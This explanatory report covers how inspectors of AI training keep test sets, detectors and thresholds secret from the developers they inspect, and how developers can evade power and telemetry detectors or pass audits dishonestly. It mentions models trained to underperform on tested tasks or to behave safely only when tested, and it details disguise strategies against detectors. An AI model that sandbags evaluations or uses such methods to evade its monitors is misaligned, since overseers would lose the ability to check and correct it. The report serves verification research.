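# Keeping an AI Inspector's Tests and Detection Methods Secret from the Developer Being Inspected

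## What inspectors of AI training keep secret, and why

An inspector of AI training is an outsider who checks how a developer trained an AI model or what the finished model can do. The inspector can be a regulator, a treaty body, a government safety institute or an independent evaluator. The developer is whoever trains or operates the model, usually a company but in some proposals a state. Much of what an inspector uses, especially test questions, loses its value once the developer has seen it.

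Inspections of this kind already happen on a modest scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that external testing is part of both the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made in 2024, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced an early trial in which six of the company's people would work inside OpenAI for four months. The more elaborate designs come from research on treaties between rival states, where the inspector cannot rely on anything the developer says.

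### How an inspection runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence of an inspection. The developer first declares which AI chips it owns, what it used them for, and with what data, code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together make up the model). The inspector then has to establish that the declared work took place and stayed within the rules, and that nothing went undeclared. Evidence can come from security features in the chips, taps on network cables, power meters, staff who share information, or the model itself, which anyone with access can question. A test turns the evidence into a verdict, which may be a simple pass or fail or a full score. Someone other than the inspector handles any enforcement.

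Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a small version of this with a single Nvidia chip. The chip's declared work was serving users' requests or sitting idle. A probe clamped to the supply cable measured the current. Software cut the recording into five-second windows, computed 25 features of each, and scored how much each window differed from the declared work. A program that uses measurements to judge whether someone broke a rule is called a detector, and the score above which it flags a window is its threshold. Three flagged windows out of five set off an alarm. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. Kimpson did not test it against an operator who tunes the hiding to the detector, which is the case where secrecy would matter.

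Developers have their own reasons to limit an inspector's access, which Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The weights of a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could sell or misuse them. Training data is expensive to assemble, may include users' private material, and can expose the developer to copyright claims. Details of the model's architecture help competitors.

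Outsiders mostly test models through an interface that runs on the developer's own computers, so every question reaches those computers in plain text. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a test confidential.

### Four kinds of inspector's secret

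Inspectors keep secret the parts of their tests and methods that would, if disclosed, make it easier for the developer to pass a check without complying. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) want the machinery of inspection built in the open, so that both sides can look for flaws in it, but at least some of the test content kept private.

Test data is the most familiar kind of material that inspectors keep secret. A test set is the collection of questions or data items an inspector uses to examine a model, such as questions that measure how far it could help someone build a biological weapon. If the questions or close copies of them get into the training data (contamination), a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. This category also includes lists of banned data. For example, a rule might forbid training on certain biological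 sequences, and the inspector would search the developer's data for those on a list. Some of this material is dangerous no matter who has it. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself have to contain such knowledge.

Replacing an exposed test set is slow and expensive, because specialists have to write new questions and make sure they measure the same thing as the old ones. A prudent inspector therefore keeps a reserve set of questions that no model has yet processed. A leaked list of banned data is even harder to replace, because the dangerous sequences stay the same and the inspector cannot swap them for others without changing the rule.

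Inspectors also keep the design of their probes and detectors secret. An inspector with access to a model's internals can train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates, say, whether an answer is deceptive. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector that reads counters on Nvidia chips once a second and distinguishes training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, provided nobody has forged the readings. For such a detector, the inspector keeps secret which measurements it takes and how it interprets them. Scoring rules can be just as sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an inspector who grades a classifier by its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. A developer who knows this can raise that rate while making the classifier worse by every other measure of quality.

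A new detector is cheaper than a new set of expert questions. If the instruments stay the same, the inspector still has to collect new recordings and test the new detector (Kimpson used 23.4 hours of measurements from one chip). If the new design relies on a different physical signal, someone has to install new sensors in the data centre.

An inspector can keep the threshold secret separately from the detector, along with the calibration that produced it. Kimpson recorded permitted work on a separate day and set the threshold so that 5% of those windows scored above it. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises the false-alarm rate, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm when no one has broken a rule. When Kimpson varied the 5% between 1% and 10%, the monitor still caught all 188 episodes and never gave more than four false alarms, so an inspector could have moved the threshold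 within that range with little effect on the results. However, the calibration recordings come from the developer's own chips, and the developer knows what it was running at the time, so with a copy of the detector it could probably work out roughly where the threshold lies.

Legal thresholds, unlike detection thresholds, have to be public, because a developer cannot obey a limit it does not know. The EU AI Act and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (since revoked) both attach duties to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats a limit of this sort as one of the goals that a treaty might have to verify. A detection threshold is a setting on the inspector's instrument, and a developer can comply fully without knowing it. Knowing it would tell the developer how much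 forbidden work might go unnoticed. There will usually be some, since inspections that rely on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise, as Baker and colleagues note.

Finally, the inspector can keep secret what it will check and when. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic that crosses the boundary of a group of AI servers. The inspector later picks a random sample of fingerprints and demands the data behind them, and equipment in a sealed environment re-runs the computation to see whether it gives the same result. The choice only has to stay secret until the developer can no longer alter its records. The inspector then announces it, and can easily replace it with another random draw.

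### What a leak allows

A developer who knows the questions or the scoring rule can, in Harack's phrase, "teach to the test". According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer might train a model to perform below its true ability on the tested tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Either change is in the model's weights and remains there after the inspection ends.

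A developer could also cheat by making its model behave differently during tests. It would not need to have seen any of the questions, only to detect that a test was under way, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could. Baker and colleagues mention the wording of prompts and the network address they come from as possible giveaways, though they think recognising a test may be difficult. Bucknall and colleagues point out that AI developers usually know about every test and control the system throughout, so they would not need to detect tests automatically. They could show the inspector one version of the model and sell another. New questions would not prevent this, so the inspector needs some way to establish that the tested and deployed models are the same.

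A developer who learns where the inspector looks, or which detector is weak, can leave the tested model alone and move the forbidden activity elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator trying to stay hidden will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole regime is about as good as its weakest part. Suppose a developer could run a forbidden job in any of three places, where the inspector's chances of catching it are 90%, 60% and 10%. A developer who knows these figures will pick the last place and face a 10% risk, while one who chooses at random faces an average risk of about 53%. Secrecy therefore adds about 43 percentage points to the risk in this toy case, but it would add nothing if all three places were equally well watched. Real violators may also have practical reasons to prefer a riskier site, or may split the work across several.

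### When both sides have something to hide

Bucknall and colleagues state the conflict in terms of sets. Write $M$ for the developer (the model's owner) and $E$ for the inspector (the evaluator). Each has a private set $P$, the part of its knowledge that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set $R$, the information that it may demand from the other so that the inspection can go ahead. A privacy problem exists when something one party requires lies in the other's private set. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions:

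$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

"Information" here includes facts, methods, access to models and datasets, and assurances, such as an assurance that the other side has not seen something.

An inspector with 300 unpublished chemistry questions might want to know whether a model can reason about chemistry or has only memorised answers. To rule out memorisation, the inspector asks to search the training data, which the developer keeps private, so $P_M \cap R_E$ contains the training data. The developer wants to be sure that the questions are not an attempt to extract information about how the model works. The obvious way to check is to read them, so $P_E \cap R_M$ contains the questions. Dropping the search for memorised answers would remove the first overlap, but the inspector could then no longer rule out memorisation, which was part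 of the test's purpose.

A better approach is to give each side only what it needs. The inspector needs a trustworthy answer to one question about the training data, not the data itself. The developer needs assurance that the chemistry questions stay within agreed bounds, but doesn't need to see them. An inspection that meets both needs while keeping the data and the questions secret satisfies the requirement of mutual privacy.

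Bucknall and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, many proposals for private auditing protected only the developer. One scheme from 2023 let outsiders run varied tests on a private model but required the developer to read and approve all the code. Two others used zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing why, and assumed that the developer could see the whole audit. A 2024 trial came closer to protecting both sides, although it showed the inspector the model's architecture. Bargaining power probably explains some of this imbalance, because inspections were voluntary and a developer who disliked the terms could refuse. Some developers promised certain customers not to retain their data, but it was unclear whether inspectors got that promise or could have checked it. The gap has since narrowed, notably with a test of a proprietary Gemini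 model on hidden prompts, which Trask and colleagues report.

### Commitments, enclaves and attestation

Most attempts at mutual privacy combine some of the same few tools. One is a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it, or recover a large file from the fingerprint alone. If a developer hands over the fingerprint of its weights today and presents different weights next month, the inspector can see that they don't match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a data centre in this way. The inspector can later demand to see the data behind particular fingerprints, which is called a challenge. Inspectors can make commitments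 too, for example to a test set, so that they can't change the questions afterwards.

A commitment fixes what a file contains but does not guarantee that the contents are true. Harack and colleagues warn that committed information that nobody ever opens could be a lie.

A secure enclave addresses a different problem, how to compute on two parties' secrets at once. It is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. They illustrate its use with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Each sends a balance into the enclave, a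 program that both have read compares the two, and only the answer comes out. In an inspection, the developer's model weights and the inspector's test set would replace the balances, and only the verdict would come out.

Each party then needs to know which program is running inside the enclave, and attestation lets them check. As the enclave loads its software, the chip computes a fingerprint of each layer and signs a report of the fingerprints with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Before sending in any data, each party checks the signature, checks that the report is recent, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the program and confirm that the fingerprints match.

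These guarantees still depend on trusting the hardware. They fail if the chip's secret numbers leak or if its manufacturer colludes with the machine's operator. Harack considers today's enclaves probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them to protect state secrets against the United States or China. Cankaya's design goes further and does without a chip that two rival states would both trust. Each side brings its own processors, which run the same check in parallel, and no result leaves the room until their outputs match.

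## How well detectors of hidden training work once the developer knows them

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Security then depends on the key, a short piece of information that users can memorise and change at will. Designers should assume that the enemy already has the design, because a design that thousands of people use is hard to keep secret and slow to replace, but Kerckhoffs did not ask armies to publish their ciphers.

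The same rule leads to the practical question of how much a detector of hidden AI training still catches when the developer has a full copy of it.

### What could serve as a detector's key

An inspector can change a detector's measurements, scoring program and threshold, but a developer who has studied the old detector will already have a good idea of how the new one works. Any detector for the same chips has to rely on the same physical differences between training and other work. Changing a cryptographic key gives more protection, because everything an adversary learned about the old key becomes useless.

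Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) tried to build a secret key into a detector of computer break-ins. The detector compared each network session with a model of normal sessions, and an attacker who knew how it built that model could have made an attack look normal. They therefore gave each installation its own key, which changed how its detector worked. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that an attacker who could send probes to a detector of this kind and see its reactions needed only a small number of probes to recover the key. A developer under inspection also sees reactions, in the form of verdicts, and each verdict reveals something about the detector's threshold.

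### Five rounds of detector against evader

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari measured how well a detector works as the evader learns more about it. The detector reads nine chip counters, which cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out of the chip. None of the counters shows the developer's code, data or weights.

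The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, the chip that most AI runs on. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 disguised ones. Another 352 were inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The remaining 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

The detector is a random forest of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second stretch of readings comes from training, based on 166 statistics computed from that stretch. Over the whole collection, it was 98.2% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If that rate applied to every 30-second stretch, a single chip doing no training would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so an inspector would need to see repeated flags before acting. The detector also transferred well between GPU models. When trained on eight models and tested on the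 ninth, it was over 99% accurate on undisguised work. A regulator could therefore use the same detector at every site, but its theft would then expose them all.

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and defender over five rounds. In each round, the evader tried new strategies aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, and the defender then retrained the detector on recordings of those strategies. They also left each strategy out of the training in turn and tested the detector on it, to measure how well it caught strategies it hadn't been trained on. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector caught.

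| Round | What the evader knew | Before retraining | After retraining, strategies seen | After retraining, strategies not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General weaknesses | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | General weaknesses | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | General weaknesses | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, single chip | General weaknesses | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | General weaknesses | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
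| 5 | The detector's full internals | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

In the fifth round, the evader could examine the round-four detector in full, and its most successful strategy escaped detection 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario for governance and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. The comparison fits because a developer with a stolen copy could privately test as many disguises as it liked and use only the ones that passed, while an outside observer would learn at most whether an alarm went off. The inspector still has some protection in this scenario, which assumes that the counter readings are genuine and that nobody has tampered with the detector.

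The drop in the table from 71% in round four to 6% in round five doesn't isolate the value of secrecy, because the strategies changed between rounds along with the evader's knowledge, and no round tried the same strategy with and without the internals. In the first round, the evader had no internals, but the detector still caught as little as 6% because it had learned only from undisguised work. At its worst, that secret but untested detector did as badly as the well-tested one did when the evader had its internals.

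The figures of 43% and 87% for unseen strategies are averages for only two families of strategy, with three and eight variants. The evader built all of these to beat the round-four detector and never saw the retrained one. The figures therefore apply to an inspector who has replaced a stolen detector and kept the replacement secret. They could fall again if the replacement were stolen too. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether an evader who has the internals can always beat the detector, and how much performance it would lose by doing so.

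### Before and after retraining with an external probe

A developer who controls the computer can forge the counters that this kind of detector reads. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping the inspector's own current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks. A random forest distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

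They then added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. Here the evader could reschedule its work freely but did not tune the disguise to the detector. The ranges below are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Evasion strategy | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% |
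| D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The added rule checks the power trace for one brief event that the forest tends to miss. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with strategy D in mind, so the 98–100% is closer to a result for a known evasion than for an unknown one. In another test, they trained the forest on all four strategies but held back some of the language models, and it detected strategy D 86–100% of the time without the added rule. The detector did worse with an unfamiliar strategy than with an unfamiliar model, which matches what Rahman and Tajdari found with the counters.

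### A detector designed on the assumption that the developer knows it

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely by assuming that the developer knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the specification of the power meter. The inspector owns the meter, and the developer cannot tamper with it. The only secret left is the random noise in the readings, which protects the detector little because, at the frequencies that matter, the ordinary fluctuations of an inference workload are about ten thousand times as strong.

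The detector needs only one meter for a whole data centre, taking at least two readings a second. During a large training run, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, and the detector has to follow it. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame $j$ it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies, numbered by $k$, compared with the typical level in that frame. The logarithm of this contrast is $L_{kj}$. The detector then finds the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

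$$V = \frac{1}{36}\,\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{36}}\left[\;\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_{k_j j} \;-\; \sum_{j=2}^{36} \left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\;\right]$$

The first sum is higher when the path stays on a strong oscillation. The second subtracts one point for each step of a sixteenth of a hertz that the path moves between frames. A rhythm that drifts slowly therefore gets a high score. Inference also makes the power fluctuate, but no slowly moving path can follow its fluctuations. In one example, an inference workload scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 that kept false alarms to 1% of five-minute windows.

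This detector caught at least 96% of the windows when the developer made no effort to hide. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight evasion strategies at 46 settings in all, and the detector caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. One strategy was much harder to catch than the rest, and its strongest form hid 73% of windows.

But a large training run lasts for weeks, so the inspector can combine weak evidence across many windows. For each window the researchers computed $p$, roughly the share of 5,000 honest windows that score at least as high. They converted it into a factor $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$, multiplied the factors as the day went on, and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A typical honest window, with $p = 0.5$, multiplies the total by about 0.7. A window that outscores all 5,000 honest ones multiplies it by about 35, so two of those at the start would be enough for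 an alarm. If honest windows are independent, the chance of accusing an honest developer stays below 0.1%, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

Of 200 day-long runs under the strongest form of evasion, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% by the end of the day. Watching for longer would probably not have caught many more, because in 25 of the runs it missed, the evidence was not growing on average. Against a second form of the same strategy, the test caught every run within six hours.

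Both forms of disguise make training much less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues measured the loss by training a small language model, with 30 million parameters, until honest and disguised training reached the same quality. One form needed 93% more compute and the other needed 267% more. The test always caught the second form within six hours, so a well-informed developer would choose the first. Adjusting the training settings to suit that form reduced the extra compute to 81%.

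All the power traces in this study are simulated, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Their model of training rests on published figures, but they built their model of inference themselves and have not compared it with recordings. The overhead figure comes from a model far smaller than any a treaty would cover. The study also tests full disclosure less thoroughly than it might seem. The researchers assumed the developer had complete knowledge but tested only eight strategies and a few variants, whereas the evader in Rahman and Tajdari's last round searched the detector's internals for weaknesses. A determined developer might find a strategy with less overhead.

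The detector can also lead to false accusations, because it recognises a rhythm and other work can have one too. In a related test, three decision rules that used similar features classified five kinds of non-training load as training in at least 97% of traces. The inspector could keep a list of harmless rhythms for each site. Even if the detector still works after it is disclosed, the list would need to stay secret, because the developer could use it to learn which rhythms the detector ignores.

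### What the developer has to give up

Kimpson and colleagues also tried two simpler tests, which look for a rhythm at a fixed frequency. Their hardest strategy hid 88% of windows from both tests without slowing training. The tests use the same meter as the better detector, but they rely on the rhythm being steady, and a developer who knows this can change it with almost no slowdown. Removing the rhythm entirely is expensive because it comes from the way many chips train one model together.

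Some detectors work only as long as the developer does not know what they look for. Others measure something that the developer can change only by giving up a lot of performance, so they remain mostly effective after a leak. Many real detectors will be a mixture. Rahman and Tajdari's forest uses 166 statistics, some of which are surely easier to alter than others, and a developer with access to the forest's internals can find out which ones it relies on. The study does not report how the round-five strategies affected performance, so it is hard to tell how well the detector would work against a developer who wants to preserve performance.

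Gargiulo and Kulp found that their strategies for disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69%. A developer using them would need 39 to 226% more chip time for the same amount of training. The strategies were not tuned to the detector, so a developer who knew the detector might lose less speed.

A third approach is to teach the detector only what permitted work looks like. Kimpson's current-probe detector does this, so hidden training has to resemble the particular work the developer declared, not just look unlike training. Someone who stole such a detector would find no list of anticipated evasions in it. But the threshold was 0.629, and the best-hidden run had windows that scored as low as 0.658. A developer who knew the threshold would see that those windows needed to score only about 0.03 lower to pass.

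Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the feature that evaders can never fake, because training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and computation takes power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that total energy is a looser limit than this suggests. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format and the data. Even when the inspector knows the format of the declared work, the energy that work uses can vary by a factor of two. An inspector who sees only the total has to allow for honest work that uses energy at the high end of the range, and hidden work can fit within that allowance.

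The study found that a power reading could not rule out a hidden workload of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and some other formats run faster. In an experiment, the researchers hid a workload equal to 0.41 of a machine's capacity. With all the further checks and assumptions they considered, the upper bound fell to 0.059, but one of those checks requires the inspector to observe the chip's clock speed, and no method for that is ready for use. Energy can still help distinguish training from inference, which is how Rahman and Tajdari use it, but it is much weaker evidence of how much computation took place.

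Tests that only question a model lack even this kind of physical burden on evasion. A theorem shows how a dishonest developer can pass an audit when it knows the audit data.

### Retraining in secret after a leak

An inspector can respond to a leak by retraining the detector and keeping the new version secret. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, retraining restored detection to 100%, but only for strategies for which the defender had labelled recordings. An inspector would not have labelled recordings of hidden training that the stolen detector missed, because those runs were recorded as permitted work. The relevant figures are therefore those for unseen strategies, which were 43% and 87% in Rahman and Tajdari's last round, and 48–88% for the hardest strategy in Gargiulo and Kulp's study when the added rule was not used.

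Rates like these may be good enough over a long run. A detector that flags 43% of hidden stretches and about 3% of honest ones will soon distinguish the two if its misses are scattered at random. At 6%, the rate for the most successful strategy before retraining, detection would be barely above the false alarm rate. If the misses are concentrated in particular runs, as in the 25 simulated runs that showed no growing evidence, watching longer does not help. The averages Rahman and Tajdari report do not show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated.

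The inspector also has to notice a leak, which is difficult because copying a detector leaves the original in place, and a developer who uses the copy well sets off no more alarms than an honest one. Kimpson warns that an absence of alarms is not evidence that a monitor works, and shows that a detector can fail completely without anyone noticing. In one test, recordings of idle time were used to set the detector's threshold but were not among the examples of permitted work used to train it. The detector then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work.

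Kimpson's remedy is a positive control, in which the inspector runs known training work through the detector and checks that it raises an alarm. The working detector flagged 100% of the control windows and the broken one 0.17%. But a positive control would probably not reveal that the developer had stolen the detector. A stolen detector still flags ordinary training, while the developer has switched to training disguised so that the detector misses it. The control would reveal this only if it resembled the developer's actual disguise, and an inspector who could produce such a control would already know most of what it needed to know.

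Replacing a detector in a hurry can also cause more false alarms for honest developers. Kimpson took two forests that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, one trained on ordinary recordings and one retrained to include disguised training, and ran both on new recordings. The retrained forest caught all three runs of a type of evasion that was new to it, while the original completely missed the hardest one. But the retrained forest also classified every window of one kind of permitted inference as training, while the original did so for only 2.4% of windows. The new recordings differed in design from those used to train the forests, so the results are not a fair measure of either forest, but they do show that an inspector should test a new detector on a wide range of permitted work before relying on it. That testing takes time because permitted work varies from day to day. In another of Kimpson's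 checks, a detector based on a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An inspector could replace its detector on a fixed schedule, without waiting for evidence of a leak, to limit how long a stolen copy stays useful. It could also keep the raw measurements and run each new detector on them. If a developer evaded the March detector, the inspector could still catch it by running the June and September detectors, which the developer had not seen when it chose how to disguise its training, on the March recordings. For Rahman and Tajdari's counters, this would mean storing fewer than 800,000 numbers per chip per day. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes about ten million readings a second, but their detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256.

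## Why an audit based on data the developer knows can be passed dishonestly

To hide training from a power meter, a developer has to change what its chips do, but if an inspector only asks it questions about a model, it can simply change the answers. Most of the theory about this kind of cheating comes from fairness audits, which check whether a decision system, such as one that screens loan applications, treats different groups of people alike.

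*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness by demographic parity, which compares the shares of two groups that get a favourable answer. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The inspector sends a batch of applications, receives a yes or no for each, and calculates the gap without seeing inside the model.

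### The theorem

Let $h_p$ be the model that serves the public and $h_m$ the model that answers the inspector. An honest developer uses the same model for both. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that comply with the rule, which here means having no gap. Let $\mathcal{H}_a$ be the set of models the inspector finds believable, given what it knows about the task. For instance, if a public file records which of 1,000 past borrowers repaid their loans, the inspector might believe any model that predicts at least 80% of those outcomes correctly.

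The inspector wants to know whether $h_m = h_p$ but cannot observe $h_p$. It therefore asks two questions that it can answer:

$$h_m \overset{?}{\in} \mathcal{F} \ \text{ (is the developer compliant?)} \qquad h_m \overset{?}{\in} \mathcal{H}_a \ \text{ (is the developer honest?)}$$

The theorem is that a developer who knows $\mathcal{H}_a$ can always pass both checks, provided that $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{H}_a$ overlap. The developer knows $\mathcal{F}$ because the rule is public. If it also knows $\mathcal{H}_a$, it can work out $\mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{H}_a$, pick any $h_m$ in it, and answer the inspector from that. The argument doesn't depend on the real model $h_p$, so the public can go on getting unfair decisions. In the loan example, the developer has the same file of 1,000 borrowers and looks for answers that are at least 80% right and approve both groups equally often.

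### Do the premises hold?

The proof is short, so the result depends almost entirely on its premises. The easiest premise to accept is that $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{H}_a$ overlap. If they had no model in common, every believable model would break the rule, and the inspector could conclude that the developer broke it without asking the developer anything. The theorem does not guarantee that a suitable $h_m$ is easy to find, but it usually is for a labelled dataset, because software for making models fairer already solves almost the same problem.

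The theorem also assumes that the developer can give the inspector answers that its users never get. Something like this seems to have happened during the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found that TikTok's official data interface did not match its public one. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) cites this case and proposes comparing the official answers with a second source that the developer does not control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match exactly, even when the developer is honest, so the inspector has to judge whether there are too many mismatches. In a test on census income data, the inspector guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, it caught 70% of manipulations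 by a developer who knew the questions and the fairness measure. The inspector should not rely on the developer's own figures for the normal rate of mismatches, because the developer could inflate them to hide its manipulation.

Finally, the developer has to recognise the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that inspectors often reveal themselves by using special research interfaces, approved network addresses or unusual patterns of questions. Regulators may also have to announce an audit in advance.

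A company can hide a problem from inspectors if it knows what they will search for, as Meta's library of advertisements shows. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta learned which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were using to search the library for scam advertisements. It ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, which cost less than checking advertisers systematically. Meta could show the regulators the same library the public saw because it had actually deleted the advertisements they would have found.

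Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* and try to keep the developer from knowing which questions the inspector will check. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, half from each group, a developer can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. In their protocol, the developer instead answers a much larger agreed set of questions and commits to the answers. The inspector then looks up a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from a database's owner which entries someone reads.

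The inspector also plants some questions whose true answers it knows from elsewhere, so it catches the developer if any of those answers have been changed. The researchers calculated how well this would work against a developer trying to hide half of its racial gap, using criminal records that courts have used to predict reoffending. When the developer knew the 1,389 audited records, it had to change 39 answers, and an inspector with 50 planted questions would catch it 68% of the time. When it knew only that the inspector would draw those records from a set of 2,778, it had to change 156 answers to be confident of passing, and the chance of catching it rose to 90%. On a dataset of hate speech where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

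The figure of 156 is probably too favourable to the inspector. The proof shows that 156 changes are enough, but fewer might also be enough. A developer that accepted roughly even odds of failing the fairness test could change about 78 answers. That is the same share of the total as 39 out of 1,389, so the inspector's planted questions would expose the developer no more often than before.

### Fixed weights and known questions

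Earlier work considered a developer who answers truthfully during the audit and changes its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced the term "manipulation-proofness" for a guarantee against this in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They assumed that the developer must keep giving the same answers to the audited questions, since the inspector could ask them again. An audit is manipulation-proof if all models that give those answers have similar fairness gaps.

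For large models this turns out to be a demanding standard. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a developer's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions does better than random sampling. The amount by which the gap could still vary is

$$2 - (s_1 + s_0),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of each group that the inspector asked about. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a value of 2 means that the audit has not constrained the developer at all. An inspector who asks about 10% of each group gets the value down to 1.8. In their experiments on three small datasets, more flexible types of model were also harder to audit.

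A developer that commits to its model's weights cannot switch models after the audit. If it must also prove that each answer comes from those weights, it cannot use one model for the inspector and another for the public. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) proposes a similar protection for real use, in which customers commit to their queries so that the developer cannot alter the records before an inspector examines them.

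A commitment does not stop the developer from preparing the model for a test it already knows. The developer can train $h_p$ itself to behave well on the test items and badly elsewhere, then commit to that model and answer every question truthfully. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, carried out this attack in a setting where the developer saw the audit data before committing. One model was over 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. In some experiments, knowing a small fraction of the audit data was enough. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the cheating.

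The cryptography in these experiments worked as designed, but it only proved a fact about the committed model on one dataset, and the inspector wanted to know how the model would behave in general. Of nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined, six were at least partly vulnerable. Most of their experiments used decision trees, although preliminary ones suggest that neural networks have the same problem. They propose that the inspector draw fresh test data only after the developer has committed to a model. *FairZK* (2025) instead keeps the test data secret, so the inspector can reuse it on other models.

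A developer may be able to pass without training on the test, by training many models in permitted ways and submitting the one that happens to do best. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) warns that an inspector who has the code and the training data could repeat the training, get the same model and notice nothing wrong. The proposed defence is to make the developer register in advance how it will choose a model, so that the inspector can check the submitted model against that plan.

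### What a private dataset can achieve

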